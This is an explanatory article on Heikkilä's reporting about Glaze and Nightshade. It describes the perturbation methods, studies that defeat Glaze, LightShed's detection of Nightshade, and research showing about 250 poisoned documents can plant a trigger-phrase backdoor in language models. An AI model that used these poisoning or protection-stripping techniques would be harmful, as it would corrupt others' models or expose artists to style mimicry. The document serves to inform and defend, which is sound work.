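# Melissa Heikkilä's reporting on Glaze, Nightshade and artists' disputes with AI companies

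## How artists' work became training data, and Heikkilä's first reports on it

Melissa Heikkilä, a technology journalist who covers artificial intelligence, joined MIT Technology Review in May 2022 after reporting on AI for Politico Europe. She moved to the Financial Times as its AI correspondent in January 2025, according to Talking Biz News. That November, MIT Technology Review introduced her as the Financial Times's tech correspondent. In October 2023 she broke the story of Nightshade, a tool that makes barely visible changes to a picture's pixels so that an AI model trained on the picture learns the wrong thing. Her article, *This new data poisoning tool lets artists fight back against generative AI*, drew on an exclusive preview of research from the SAND Lab, Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng's group at the University of Chicago.

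By then Heikkilä had followed the underlying dispute for more than a year. It concerns text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, AI systems that produce a picture from a written description (a prompt). Their developers trained them on pictures that automated programs had copied (scraped) from websites, often without asking the artists.

### From a web page to a model

Training starts with a picture and its caption. Software adds random noise to the picture, and the model, a neural network, has to work out what noise went in, using only the spoiled picture and a numerical encoding of the caption. In symbols, training adjusts the network ε_θ so that the error

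‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

becomes small on average, where ε is the noise, x_t the picture after noise of strength t, and c the encoded caption. After enough of these exercises the network can generate pictures: it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, with the user's prompt in place of the caption.

A model learns an artist's name the same way it learns any other word. If the name appears in the captions of many pictures that share a style, connecting the name with that style reduces the model's errors, so training strengthens the connection. The model can therefore learn to imitate an artist without anyone at the company deciding that it should.

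Stable Diffusion's image-caption pairs came from LAION-5B, a public index that the German nonprofit LAION released in 2022. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) described in *LAION-5B* how they built it. They started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and picked out images with alt text, the description that a web author attaches to an image for screen readers and search engines. About 300 low-cost cloud machines downloaded the images. The team then filtered the pairs without regard to who owned the images. They removed captions under five characters and files under 5 kilobytes, then ran the rest through CLIP, an OpenAI model that places images and texts in a shared feature space, a numerical space where items the model treats as similar lie close together. They kept an English pair only if its image and caption had a similarity score of at least 0.28, out of a maximum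 of 1. This step removed around 90% of some 50 billion images and left 5.85 billion.

Schuhmann and colleagues strongly recommended using the data set only for academic research. By the time their paper appeared, the startup Stability AI had trained Stable Diffusion on parts of the data set and released the model for commercial and noncommercial use.

LAION-5B contains only links, captions and some scores, so anyone who trains on such an index has to download the images themselves. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) describe the consequences in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*. The owner of a web address can remove or replace a picture, and the next person to download the set gets whatever is there. That exposes trainers to data poisoning, in which someone places altered examples in training data so that the model behaves wrongly. Deleting a link from the index also doesn't remove copies that a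 company has already downloaded.

All of this produces a base model, the general model that a company offers to every user. Fine-tuning is a smaller job, in which someone continues training the base model on a small set of images, for example 10 to 20 works by one artist, until it can imitate that artist on request. Both methods can be used for style mimicry, the production of new images in a living artist's style. A base model can only mimic artists whose names and pictures it learned in training, while fine-tuning works on any artist with a portfolio online.

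### The Rutkowski article

Heikkilä published *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it* in September 2022, a few weeks after Stable Diffusion's release. The article was about Greg Rutkowski, a Polish digital artist who paints fantasy landscapes in a classical style and has illustrated for Dungeons & Dragons and Magic: The Gathering. His name appeared in about 93,000 prompts on Lexica, a website that tracked more than 10 million Stable Diffusion images and their prompts. Michelangelo, Pablo Picasso and Leonardo da Vinci each appeared in around 2,000 or fewer.

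The comparison needs some care because even 93,000 is under 1% of Lexica's collection, and the count measures how often people typed an artist's name, which partly depends on fashion. Heikkilä reported that Disco Diffusion, an earlier image generator, had offered Rutkowski's name as an example prompt, which probably helped make it popular.

Her other explanations concern the training data. Rutkowski is prolific, and many of his illustrations are online in high quality. He had also added English alt text when he uploaded them, to help people with visual impairments and search engines. LAION's pipeline looked for this kind of label. Many of his pictures came from ArtStation, where artists keep portfolios, but artists' own uploads were only part of the training data. The technologist Andy Baio, who analysed 12 million of the 600 million images used in training, told Heikkilä that a large share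 came from third-party sites such as Pinterest and Fine Art America.

When version 2 of Stable Diffusion arrived in November 2022, users noticed that it copied particular artists less well and guessed that Stability AI had removed those artists' work from the training data. The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, told The Verge (2022) that it had not filtered out artists and that the difference came from changes in how the software encodes and retrieves data. So how well an artist's name worked as a prompt depended on the software that turned words into numbers as well as on the training pictures.

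Rutkowski told Heikkilä that at first he thought the attention might bring him a new audience. Then he searched for his name to see whether a piece he had worked on was out, and found images that carried his name but were not his. The model was a month old, and in a year, he said, "I probably won't be able to find my work out there". He was worried about search results as much as imitation, because clients look for an illustrator by name. He did not blame the people typing his name into the model, for whom it was "a cool experiment".

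Stability AI's chief technology officer, Tom Mason, replied that the model's licence bars unlawful uses and so leaves the responsibility with users. He acknowledged open questions and differing legal opinions, which he expected time to resolve. He told artists who wanted their work removed from the data set to write to LAION, which he described as independent of the company. LAION was a separate nonprofit, though Stability AI helped to fund it. Carolyn Henderson, who manages her husband Steve's painting career, had already contacted Stability AI directly. She told Heikkilä that the company neither acknowledged nor answered her request.

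### Opting out of Stable Diffusion 3

Three months later, in December 2022, Heikkilä reported in *Artists can now opt out of the next version of Stable Diffusion* that Stability AI would work with Spawning, an organisation that the Berlin artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst had founded that September. Artists could already search LAION-5B for their pictures on Spawning's website, Have I Been Trained, and could now mark the ones they wanted left out of the next model's training data. Dryhurst said they would have "around a couple of weeks" to do so.

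Stability AI's spokesperson said the company was listening to artists and wanted to improve the data set by letting people opt out or, if their work was missing, opt in. Dryhurst hoped the service would supplement legislation, or make up for its absence, until clear standards existed. In a statement to the US Congress the following May, Stability AI (2023) called its training fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying of protected work without permission. It still promised to honour opt-outs in upcoming releases. On that view, the opt-out was voluntary and the company could set its terms.

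Karla Ortiz, a San Francisco illustrator who had found her own work in the data, objected to an opt-out because it means, she told Heikkilä, that "every single artist in the world is automatically opted in". She wanted Stability AI to destroy both the database and the models trained on it. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) develop her objection further in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*. Copyright normally requires consent before use, they argue, and an opt-out reverses that order. It also comes too late for any model that has already trained on the work. Later models can then learn from pictures that the first one generated, and by that point nobody can trace the original artist.

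The window stayed open longer than Dryhurst had said, closing on 3 March 2023, according to The Decoder. Spawning collected opt-outs for about 80 million images, or 78 million in the announcement that HOLO quoted. The Decoder put that at roughly 3% of the more than two billion images in the LAION data that Stable Diffusion used. According to Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023), people opted out a little over 40,000 works through Have I Been Trained, and more than 79 million came through deals with platforms such as ArtStation and large rightholders such as the picture agency Shutterstock.

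About one in 2,000 opt-outs came from the tool built for artists. *Artists can now opt out of generative AI. It's not enough*, a 2023 essay in Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's newsletter, explains why. Many artists did not know that their pictures were in the data. Those who did had to upload each image and select every match in the search results, and copies on other sites were hard to find. At one minute per image and $15 an hour, opting out 100 million images would take $25 million worth of artists' time, about a quarter of what Stability AI had raised by then.

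### Blocking the crawlers

Artists can also try to keep the scraping programs, or crawlers, off their sites. They usually use robots.txt, a text file at the root of a website that lists which pages each crawler may fetch. The file can't block a crawler that ignores it.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) surveyed 203 artists for *Somesite I Used To Crawl*. Over 97% wanted some way to block AI crawlers, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. They also examined 1,182 artists' websites. Eight companies hosted more than three quarters of them, and only one of those companies' plans, the paid version of Wix, let customers edit robots.txt. None of the Wix customers in the sample had done so. Squarespace offered a single button to disallow AI crawlers, and 17% of the artists using Squarespace had turned it on. Carbonmade, a small portfolio host, blocked two AI crawlers for all its customers by default.

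Defaults matter just as much on the wider web. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026. On platforms that switched on an AI opt-out for their customers, 60% to 95% of sites carried one, compared with at most 2.1% on platforms where owners had to switch it on themselves, and 0.19% on Squarespace. Most of these sites do not belong to artists. Liu and colleagues' figure of 17% suggests that artists are far keener to opt out than the average site owner, though most of them still had not used the opt-out.

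Liu and colleagues tested whether AI companies comply by putting up two sites whose robots.txt files barred AI crawlers and logging visits for six months, to March 2025. Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted, and seven complied, including those that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta use to gather training data. Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, fetched the file but took the pages anyway. Of 23 third-party crawlers that fetch pages for apps inside ChatGPT, only one read the file and followed it. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, watched 130 bots on Duke University's websites for 40 days and found that bots complied less with stricter rules, and that AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. *terms.txt* (2026) recounts that in August 2025 the network company Cloudflare documented the AI search firm Perplexity using undeclared crawlers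 on sites that had barred its declared one.

An artist can therefore expect the largest companies' training crawlers to stay out, if the host allows the request. But a site that blocks Google's main crawler outright can disappear from search results, as Rutkowski feared, because that crawler serves both search and AI.

Robots.txt also doesn't govern every step by which a picture reaches a data set. Stability AI told Congress that Stable Diffusion's training data complied with it, and Common Crawl does follow the file when it collects pages, but the images are downloaded later, in a separate step. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examined CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion image-text pairs that also comes from Common Crawl and overlaps heavily with LAION-5B. CommonPool's download tool checks for tags on individual images by default but ignores a site's robots.txt. Lee and colleagues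 estimated that about 122 million English-language entries in CommonPool had a copyright notice. Of the images from the 50 most common sources, 60% came from sites whose terms forbid scraping.

### Why artists looked for a technical defence

Opt-outs and robots.txt work only if AI companies choose to honour them. Illustrator Eva Toorenent told Heikkilä for the October 2023 article that opt-outs make artists jump through hoops and leave the companies with all the power. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists, assumes that some companies and individuals will always ignore artists' wishes, and argues for protective tools that give artists collective leverage.

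Opting out also did not protect artists from fine-tuning. A reader commenting on the Kapoor and Narayanan essay pointed out that even if a base model honoured every opt-out, someone could still tune it on an ordinary computer to copy one person's style. Spawning's list could not stop a stranger from doing this with 20 pictures saved from a portfolio.

A defence inside the picture would remain in every copy. Glaze, which the SAND Lab released before Nightshade, was the first such tool that many artists tried. About 120 of the 203 artists in Liu and colleagues' survey said they used it. Of the 38 who had their own website and already knew about robots.txt, 11 had used it. The survey probably overstates how widely artists use Glaze, since the team recruited through artists' own networks and included Zhao and Shawn Shan, two of its developers.

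## Glaze: how it masks a style, and whether the mask holds

In 2020, before it began working for artists, Zhao's group published Fawkes, a program that slightly alters a person's photos so that a facial recognition system trained on them fails to recognise that person. In her November 2024 feature, *The AI lab waging a guerrilla war over exploitative AI*, Heikkilä recounts how this work led Zhao to join a video call in November 2022 with the Concept Art Association, an American advocacy group for commercial artists. Karla Ortiz, who objected to Stability AI's opt-out a month later, told Zhao she wanted a tool that would make a model produce rubbish, such as "bananas", when someone typed in her name.

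*Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023), the research paper behind the tool, dates the first contact to September 2022 and mentions several online meetings, so the call in the feature was probably not the first. Heikkilä writes that more than 1,200 artists took part in the survey that followed, but the paper reports 1,207 respondents, of whom 1,156 were artists and the rest were other people from the art world. Of the artists, 97% expected AI to reduce some artists' job security, and 88% thought it would discourage new students. To the researchers' surprise, the existence of AI art bothered most respondents less than the scraping of their work without permission or payment.

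The paper's first author was Shawn Shan, a doctoral student in the group who had also led the work on Fawkes. MIT Technology Review named Shan its Innovator of the Year in September 2024, and Heikkilä wrote the profile.

### How Glaze changes a picture

When Shan and colleagues adapted Fawkes to art, artists rated the protection successful only 41% of the time. A facial recognition model mainly has to record whose face is in a picture, but a text-to-image model has to be able to rebuild the whole picture. Its feature space therefore also holds the objects, their positions, the colours and much else, and small changes to the pixels move a picture less far within it. Fawkes spread the little visible change it could make across everything in the picture, when only the style needed to change.

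But nobody has a formula for style. Glaze gets around this by making a second version of the picture that differs from the first in style and little else, then nudging the original towards it. In the paper's notation, it looks for the perturbation δₓ that achieves

min Dist(Φ(x + δₓ), Φ(Ω(x, T))), subject to |δₓ| < p

Here x is the original picture and T is a target style unlike the artist's own. Ω(x, T) is x redrawn in style T. Φ is the feature extractor, the part of an image model that turns a picture into a point in feature space, and Dist is the distance between two such points. |δₓ| measures how visible the change is, and p is the most the artist will tolerate.

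Suppose a painter who works in muted, realistic oils wants to post a picture of a harbour. Glaze first runs a set of her pictures through Φ and averages the results, which gives a single point for her style. It does the same for many other styles (1,119 in the paper's tests) and ranks them by their distance from hers. It then picks one at random, say Van Gogh's, from those between the 50th and 75th percentiles.

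Next, Stable Diffusion redraws the harbour in the style of Van Gogh, with the same boats at the same quay but thick, swirling brushstrokes. The painter never posts this copy, which Glaze uses only as a target.

Glaze then goes back to the original and adjusts its pixels over 500 rounds, so that Φ's description of it moves closer to that of the Van Gogh version. Since the boats are in the same places in both pictures, most of the difference left to close is style. The limit on visible change is a soft one, because what the program actually minimises is

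‖Φ(Ω(x, T)) − Φ(x + δₓ)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(δₓ) − p, 0)

LPIPS is a standard estimate of how different two images look to a person. The second term is zero while the change stays within p. It grows once the change exceeds p, and α sets how fast. The whole process took 1.2 minutes per picture on a graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor.

The harbour picture on the painter's website still looks like muted oils to a visitor. But if someone downloads it with 20 of her other glazed pictures and fine-tunes a model on them under her name, the model learns to connect her name with a style shifted towards Van Gogh's. The shift doesn't have to be complete. A facial recognition system may still identify the right person despite a small error, but a small error in an image model's version of a style makes the picture slightly wrong, and a realistic portrait with patches of Van Gogh brushwork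 is of little use to a forger.

### The team's own tests

Shan and colleagues tested Glaze on four working artists, who each supplied 26 to 34 private pictures, and on 195 historical painters. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on each artist's work, with and without Glaze. They asked members of the art community to judge the results for 13 of the artists. Each participant saw four imitations beside four originals and rated the protection on a five-point scale. The team counted the top two ratings as success.

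At p = 0.05, the setting used throughout, 94.3% of ratings for working artists and 93.3% for historical artists counted as successes. Without Glaze, both figures were under 5%. More than 92% of the artists surveyed said they would post pictures altered to that degree, and a third would accept p = 0.2, where the changes are obvious. Many already watermarked their work or posted it at low resolution, so they were used to giving up some quality.

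Most artists have years of unprotected work online, so the team also mixed glazed and unglazed pictures in the training set. With only a quarter of the pictures glazed, 87.2% of ratings still counted as success. Over 40% of the artists with work online expected to post enough new pictures in a year for glazed ones to exceed 20% of their total, slightly below the 25% tested. The team concedes that someone could still copy an established artist from older pictures alone.

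The researchers also tried to defeat their own tool with common image processing, and participants' ratings stayed above 85%. This turned out to be their weakest claim. The question participants answered also favoured Glaze, since a blurred or broken imitation counted as a success just as much as one in the wrong style. Over 88% of the artists surveyed wanted to use the tool.

The SAND Lab released Glaze as a free program in March 2023, and by June artists had downloaded it more than 740,000 times. The paper states that Glaze will not stay ahead of attackers forever, and its authors say they repeatedly told users this.

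### The ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind study

The first published attack on Glaze, called IMPRESS, appeared in late 2023. Glaze's developers objected that the IMPRESS researchers had relied on automated scores and that the attack did little against artists who weren't already famous. Hönig, Rando and colleagues answered both objections in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (June 2024). They used human judges, and half of the ten artists in their study were contemporary.

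The researchers protected 18 pictures by each artist with Glaze 1.1.1, then the newest version, at its strongest setting. They did the same with two other tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. To imitate each artist's style, they then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the protected pictures, either as they were or after one of four clean-up methods. Three of these methods only processed the pictures before fine-tuning, using ordinary, publicly available tools.

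Online workers compared each imitation with one from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected work, and chose the better picture and the closer match in style. Five people judged every pair. If a protection had no effect at all, the forger's picture would win about half the time, and if it worked perfectly, almost never. For Glaze the averages were:

| What the forger used | Won on quality | Won on style |
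| --- | --- | --- |
| Glazed pictures, untouched | 22.2% | 30.8% |
| Glazed pictures after the most effective clean-up | 39.4% | 41.6% |
| The best of the four clean-ups for each picture | 56.6% | 51.2% |

The first row is awkward for Glaze because nobody was trying to get around the protection. Hönig and colleagues calculated that the original paper's results implied a figure of at most 10%. They attribute the gap to the fine-tuning software, which an artist can't choose for a stranger. The script that Glaze's developers shared with them used an older version of Stable Diffusion than the paper reported, and it imitated artists less well even from unprotected pictures.

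The last row favors the forger, who gets four attempts while the other side gets one, though a real forger could also keep trying. The middle row is the fairer estimate. There, one round of ordinary processing removed most of the protection, but not all.

Results also varied a lot between artists. The best of four attempts won only 24% of the time on quality against one anonymous contemporary artist, but 66% for Alphonse Mucha, the Art Nouveau illustrator. The model had also copied the anonymous artist poorly from unprotected pictures, so the lower figure doesn't mean Glaze protected that artist well.

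The judges were not artists. Most artists the team approached didn't want to help expose weaknesses in tools they relied on. Hönig and colleagues argue that ordinary viewers matter anyway, because they are the people who might buy an imitation. Some artists in Glaze's own survey had similarly said that they could tell AI copies from originals up close but doubted that the public would.

### Zhao's reply and Glaze 2.1

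In Heikkilä's feature, Zhao replied that the researchers had tested an older version of Glaze and that no security tool is perfect. The main experiment did use an older version. The researchers then tried Glaze 2.0 on one artist, Stas Voloshin, and still got an almost perfect imitation. But Voloshin draws in a cartoon style, and Glaze's developers consider flat, smooth pictures the most vulnerable.

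In a longer reply on their website, the developers argued that the clean-up removes part of the art along with the perturbation, so the forger trains on damaged pictures. They expected faces and heavily textured work to suffer most. Hönig and colleagues had checked for this by cleaning up unprotected originals, two each from six artists, and asking people to compare them with the untouched versions. People preferred the processed picture 50% of the time for quality and 48.3% for style. Twelve pictures are too few to rule out damage to particular kinds of art. The developers' evidence was also limited, because their first tests used their own reconstruction of the attack, and they later added that the attackers' code produced better images.

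The developers released Glaze 2.1 with their reply, and it was meant to resist this attack. They said it was stronger than earlier versions, but that results still varied by artist and style. Hönig and colleagues acknowledged that the update targeted their methods, but pointed out that it did not help pictures already online with the old protection.

Outside researchers have since tested Glaze 2.1. In *BridgePure*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024) included it in a test of their attack on one artist's work. They assumed that the forger also had a few of the artist's unprotected pictures, perhaps from before the artist started using Glaze or from photographs taken in a gallery. They report that, with these pictures, their method removed protections more thoroughly than earlier methods and left the brushstrokes intact. The assumption fits most working artists, since few have glazed everything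 they have shown.

Attackers' tools also improve without anyone working on attacks. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, removed image protections using general-purpose image models that were not built for the task, and found that newer, larger models generally did it better. Their tests on style mimicry used Mist, which targets the same part of an image model as Glaze. With Mist in place, an automated classifier listed Van Gogh among its top three guesses for 1.3% of the imitations of his work. After the clean-up it did so for 74.6%, though Van Gogh was its first guess for only 4.1%. This small test relied on an automated judge and did not directly measure Glaze 2.1's protection, but it suggests that a fix aimed at one attack may not last long.

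The current version of Glaze is 2.2. The project's home page, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, mentions only one change in this version, support for newer Nvidia graphics cards.

### Is weak protection better than none?

Both sides expect attackers to break particular versions of Glaze, but they disagree about whether artists are still better off using it. Heikkilä presents this disagreement in her feature.

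Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, co-wrote the 2024 study. He and his colleagues argue that the artist always has to move first. Once a picture is online, its protection is fixed, and a forger can wait for a better attack. An artist who trusts a broken tool may post work they would otherwise have held back, and end up worse off than with no tool. The researchers want developers to show a very high degree of confidence in such tools before the press promotes them, and they urge people to look for other kinds of protection.

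Glaze's developers read this as an argument that nobody should release a tool that might one day fail. They compared Glaze to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes beat them. They wrote that artists are being harmed now, and that most artists understand that protecting their work will take continual effort.

The comparison with virus scanners is imperfect, because updating a scanner protects the computer from that day on, but updating Glaze doesn't change the perturbation in pictures people have already saved. The developers say artists can glaze their pictures again and replace the old ones, which helps against future scrapers but not against anyone who already has a copy.

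The risk of using Glaze depends largely on what an artist would do without it. Over 95% of the artists in the 2023 survey posted work online. About half of those expected to cut back or had already done so, and 55% of that group thought cutting back would seriously hurt their careers. An artist who has to post to find clients loses little by using Glaze, which takes a few minutes per picture and leaves some faint marks. Tramèr and his colleagues describe a danger to artists who would have kept new work offline but now post it because of Glaze. It is unclear how many artists are in that position. The developers say most artists understand the tool's limits, but they cite no survey to support this.

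*How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (2026) presents a tool that tries to predict how well a particular picture is protected before the artist posts it. The paper reports that some pictures are hard to protect whichever method is used, so a good average can hide many failures. The tool can warn an artist that no available setting is likely to protect a given picture well enough. According to the paper, it is still an open question which methods hold up against the strongest clean-ups.

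In *Four ways to protect your art from AI*, published the same month as the feature, Heikkilä recommends Glaze but calls using such tools "a calculated risk", because artists can't add protection to a picture they have already released. Her reasoning is close to Tramèr's, but she reaches a different conclusion. The Glaze project seems content with her coverage and lists one of her articles among the "Big/comprehensive" ones on its press page.

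She also suggests that artists think about where they post, and points them to Cara. This portfolio site grew out of the backlash against AI and works with Glaze's developers. Cara labels its members' pictures as off limits for AI training, but companies can ignore the label, just as they can ignore robots.txt.

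## Nightshade: what the October 2023 story reported, and what the evidence shows

Glaze is meant to protect artists from fine-tuning. The SAND Lab built Nightshade to damage the base model itself.

Heikkilä's article of 23 October 2023 in MIT Technology Review presented Nightshade as a deterrent. It said that if enough artists posted poisoned pictures, a company that scraped them without asking would risk damaging its model. In the team's main experiment, she reported, Stable Diffusion drew dogs with too many limbs and cartoonish faces after training on 50 poisoned pictures of dogs. With 300, its dogs looked like cats. The poisoning also affected prompts using related words such as "puppy", "husky" and "wolf". Zhao acknowledged that people could misuse the technique, but said they would need thousands of poisoned samples to do real damage to larger, more powerful models.

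Heikkilä quoted three computer scientists who had not worked on Nightshade. Gautam Kamath of the University of Waterloo called the research "fantastic". Vitaly Shmatikov of Cornell knew of no robust defence, but he also knew of no attack on a modern model outside a laboratory. Junfeng Yang of Columbia thought Nightshade could have a big impact if it made companies more willing to pay royalties. Eva Toorenent, an artist, told Heikkilä that companies would now risk "destroying their entire model". Another artist, Autumn Beverly, had taken her work offline after finding it in LAION's data, and said Nightshade and Glaze had given her the confidence to post again. Meta, Google, Stability AI and OpenAI did not respond to Heikkilä's request for comment.

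The story spread quickly. The World Economic Forum's *What is Nightshade* (2023) quoted Heikkilä's line about dogs becoming cats, and Gizmodo's *Artists Can Fight Back Against AI by Killing Art Generators* based its account on Zhao's comments to her.

### Why a few hundred pictures might matter

Earlier attacks on image classifiers often had to corrupt 20% or more of the training data, which seemed impractical for a model trained on billions of pictures. In *Nightshade*, the research paper behind the tool, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) argued that an attacker only has to outweigh the training pictures connected with one subject, and that there are surprisingly few of those. They call this "concept sparsity".

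To measure it, they counted nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a subset of LAION-5B with 600 million image-caption pairs. More than 92% of the nouns each appeared in under 0.04% of captions. "Dragon" appeared in 0.049%, or about 294,000 pictures. A model also learns about dragons from captions that use related words, and including those raises the share to 0.104%, or about 624,000 pictures. Some subjects are much harder to outweigh, such as "portrait", for which the wider count is almost 20 million.

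The team first tried a crude attack, mislabelling pictures. To turn dogs into cats, they paired pictures of cats with captions about dogs. In a small model that they trained from scratch, 500 such pairs made 82% of the resulting pictures wrong, according to human judges. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), then Stability AI's newest model, showed only weak effects at 500 pairs but clear ones at 1,000. However, anyone can see that the captions are wrong, and a filter that compares images with captions, as LAION's did, caught 89% of the mislabelled pairs.

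### How Nightshade hides the poison

Nightshade changes the features that a model computes from a picture, while the visible picture still matches its caption. To make the word "dragon" produce buses, for example, someone would use pictures that look like dragons and are captioned as dragons, but whose features resemble those of a bus.

The method starts with real pictures of dragons and their captions. It ranks the captions by how closely a model's text encoder relates them to the word "dragon" and picks at random from the top 5,000, because a caption that is mostly about something else would weaken the effect. It then has an image model generate many pictures from the prompt "a photo of a bus". Generated pictures are alike enough to push the model in one direction, whereas real photographs of buses vary more and their effects on training partly cancel out.

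Finally, it pairs each dragon with one of these buses and looks for the perturbation δ that achieves

min D(F(x_t + δ), F(x^a)), subject to ‖δ‖ < p

Here x_t is the dragon picture that goes with caption t, and x^a is the generated image of a bus. As in Glaze's formula, F is the feature extractor, D measures distance in feature space and p limits the visible change. A person sees a dragon with a fitting caption, while a model in training receives features close to those of a bus, labelled "dragon".

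Nightshade differs from Glaze in its target, which is a picture of something else. When the team used Glaze to poison a model, it needed 800 samples, only slightly fewer than simply mislabelling images. Heikkilä slightly overstated the case when she called Nightshade's changes invisible. The method keeps them small, but the paper's limit of 0.07 was looser than the 0.05 used in the Glaze tests.

### What "less than 100" samples means

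Shan and colleagues report that Nightshade can control what SDXL draws for a prompt with fewer than 100 poisoned samples. Across the four models they tested, 50 samples gave a success rate of 70–80%, and 200 gave more than 84%. Of the pictures that still showed the right subject at 50 samples, participants rated only 20% usable, which fits Heikkilä's description of dogs with too many limbs.

How far this applies to a commercial model depends on how much clean data the poison competed with. The team trained its small model from scratch on one million pairs, with an average of 2,260 pictures related to each subject. For SDXL and the other two large models, it continued training the finished versions on 100,000 new pairs, or 50,000 according to the paper's appendix.

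If dragons were as common as they are in LAION-Aesthetic, 100,000 pairs would include about 49 pictures captioned "dragon", or 104 counting related words. So 100 poisoned dragon pictures would roughly match the number of clean ones in that round of training. The result is still striking, because SDXL had already learned its subjects from a far larger collection and lost them quickly. But it doesn't show that 100 pictures would have any effect in a full training run.

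Another of the team's experiments is a better guide. As the researchers added clean pictures to the small model's training data, the number of poisoned samples needed for 90% success rose in proportion, to about 2% of the clean pictures related to the subject. In LAION-Aesthetic, 2% would be around 12,500 pictures for "dragon" and nearly 400,000 for "portrait". These are long extrapolations from a small model, but the dragon figure is consistent with Zhao's caveat about thousands of samples.

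More recent research seems at first to contradict this. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on text that included poisoned documents. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of AI security, treats this as a general finding about poisoning.

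Souly and colleagues' result probably doesn't carry over to Nightshade. They taught their models to produce gibberish after a special trigger phrase. Ordinary text doesn't train the models to follow that phrase with anything else, so adding more of it barely weakens the attack. Nightshade has to change what a model associates with a common word such as "dragon", and every unpoisoned picture of a dragon in the training data reinforces the word's usual meaning.

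The closest evidence from large image collections comes from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). The researchers altered 1,000 of 400 million images to make a model that matches images with text misclassify one chosen picture, and succeeded 60% of the time. Misleading a model about a single picture is much easier than changing everything it draws for a word. The study is more worrying because it shows how cheaply someone could get poisoned images into a data set. An attacker can buy expired web domains that an index still links to and put new pictures there. The researchers found enough suitable domains for $1,000.

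### Damage beyond the target word

A company could easily avoid a poisoned word if the damage stopped there, for example by changing "dog" to "puppy" before passing the prompt to the model. To test this, the team poisoned single subjects in SDXL and then asked for others. They grouped the other subjects by their distance from the poisoned one in the model's text feature space, and an automated classifier counted how many pictures came out wrong:

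| Distance from the poisoned subject | Wrong after 100 samples | Wrong after 300 samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The subject itself | 85% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 22% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 5% | 6% |

The result in the last row is no worse than that of an undamaged model, which got up to 8% wrong. On average, only about 18 other subjects lay within a distance of 6, while more than 1,900 lay beyond 9. The spread that Heikkilä described therefore does happen, but only to nearby subjects.

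The damage can also spread through associations that the distances don't capture. Poisoning "fantasy art" spoiled requests for paintings by Michael Whelan, a well-known fantasy artist, but didn't affect requests for Van Gogh's style. When the team poisoned an art style with 200 samples, more than 91% of requests that named only an artist from that style also failed. This may be the paper's most useful result for artists who don't want people to use their names as prompts.

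Toorenent's hope of destroying an entire model rests on a separate experiment. The team poisoned 250 subjects in SDXL at once, with 100 samples each, and the model's pictures scored worse on standard measures than those of a 2017 system, even for prompts nobody had attacked. At 500 subjects the output looked like random noise. But poisoning 250 subjects took 25,000 pictures, a fifth of the training data if the team used its usual 100,000 clean pairs. The small model, with its million clean pairs, needed about 500 poisoned subjects to become that bad. Artists acting separately are very unlikely to reach such proportions in a commercial data set.

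### From preview to download

Heikkilä reported that the team had submitted the paper to the security conference USENIX, but it appeared instead at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024.

She also reported that the team would build Nightshade into Glaze. Instead, it released Nightshade as a separate program on 18 January 2024. In *Download Nightshade* (2024), last updated that April, the Glaze Project said it was still testing a combined tool. It told artists to apply Nightshade first and Glaze second until that tool was ready, and warned that using both could leave more visible marks. It also advised artists whose style people might copy not to post pictures with Nightshade alone. Nightshade does not protect the picture it alters, so someone like Beverly, who returned to posting because of these tools, would also need Glaze, and there are doubts about how well Glaze works.

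The third plan was to make the code open source so that others could build their own versions. According to Tech Newsday's *University of Chicago “Nightshade” poisons AI to protect artists*, Zhao was only considering this in early 2024. In Heikkilä's November 2024 feature, an expert says that the team released the code, but the project's download page offers only finished programs for Windows and Mac. The team kept Glaze's code closed to make attacks harder, and the same reasoning would apply to Nightshade.

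People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. By June 2025, Nightshade and Glaze together had almost nine million downloads, according to the University of Cambridge. Neither number measures how many poisoned pictures are online or in training data.

### Finding and removing the poison

Heikkilä wrote that poisoned data is very hard to remove because companies would have to find and delete every corrupted sample. The team's own 2023 tests supported this. The researchers tried filtering out pictures that were unusually hard for a model to learn from, and pictures that matched their captions poorly. Each method caught 47% of the poisoned samples while wrongly rejecting 10% of the clean data. That left about 159 of 300 poisoned samples, still more than enough for the attack to work.

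They also replaced all the captions with ones written by software. This barely helped, because the software recognised a poisoned picture of a dog as a dog, as a person would, and captioned it "dog", which restored the pairing that Nightshade needs. The team acknowledged that a company might build a better filter by training it on Nightshade's output.

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) did much the same thing in *LightShed*. Anyone can download Nightshade, so they could make as many poisoned pictures as they liked and train a model to recognise what the program adds. LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones. It could then remove the perturbation, making the pictures usable for training again. Keeping Nightshade's source code private did not prevent this, because the attack needs only the program's output.

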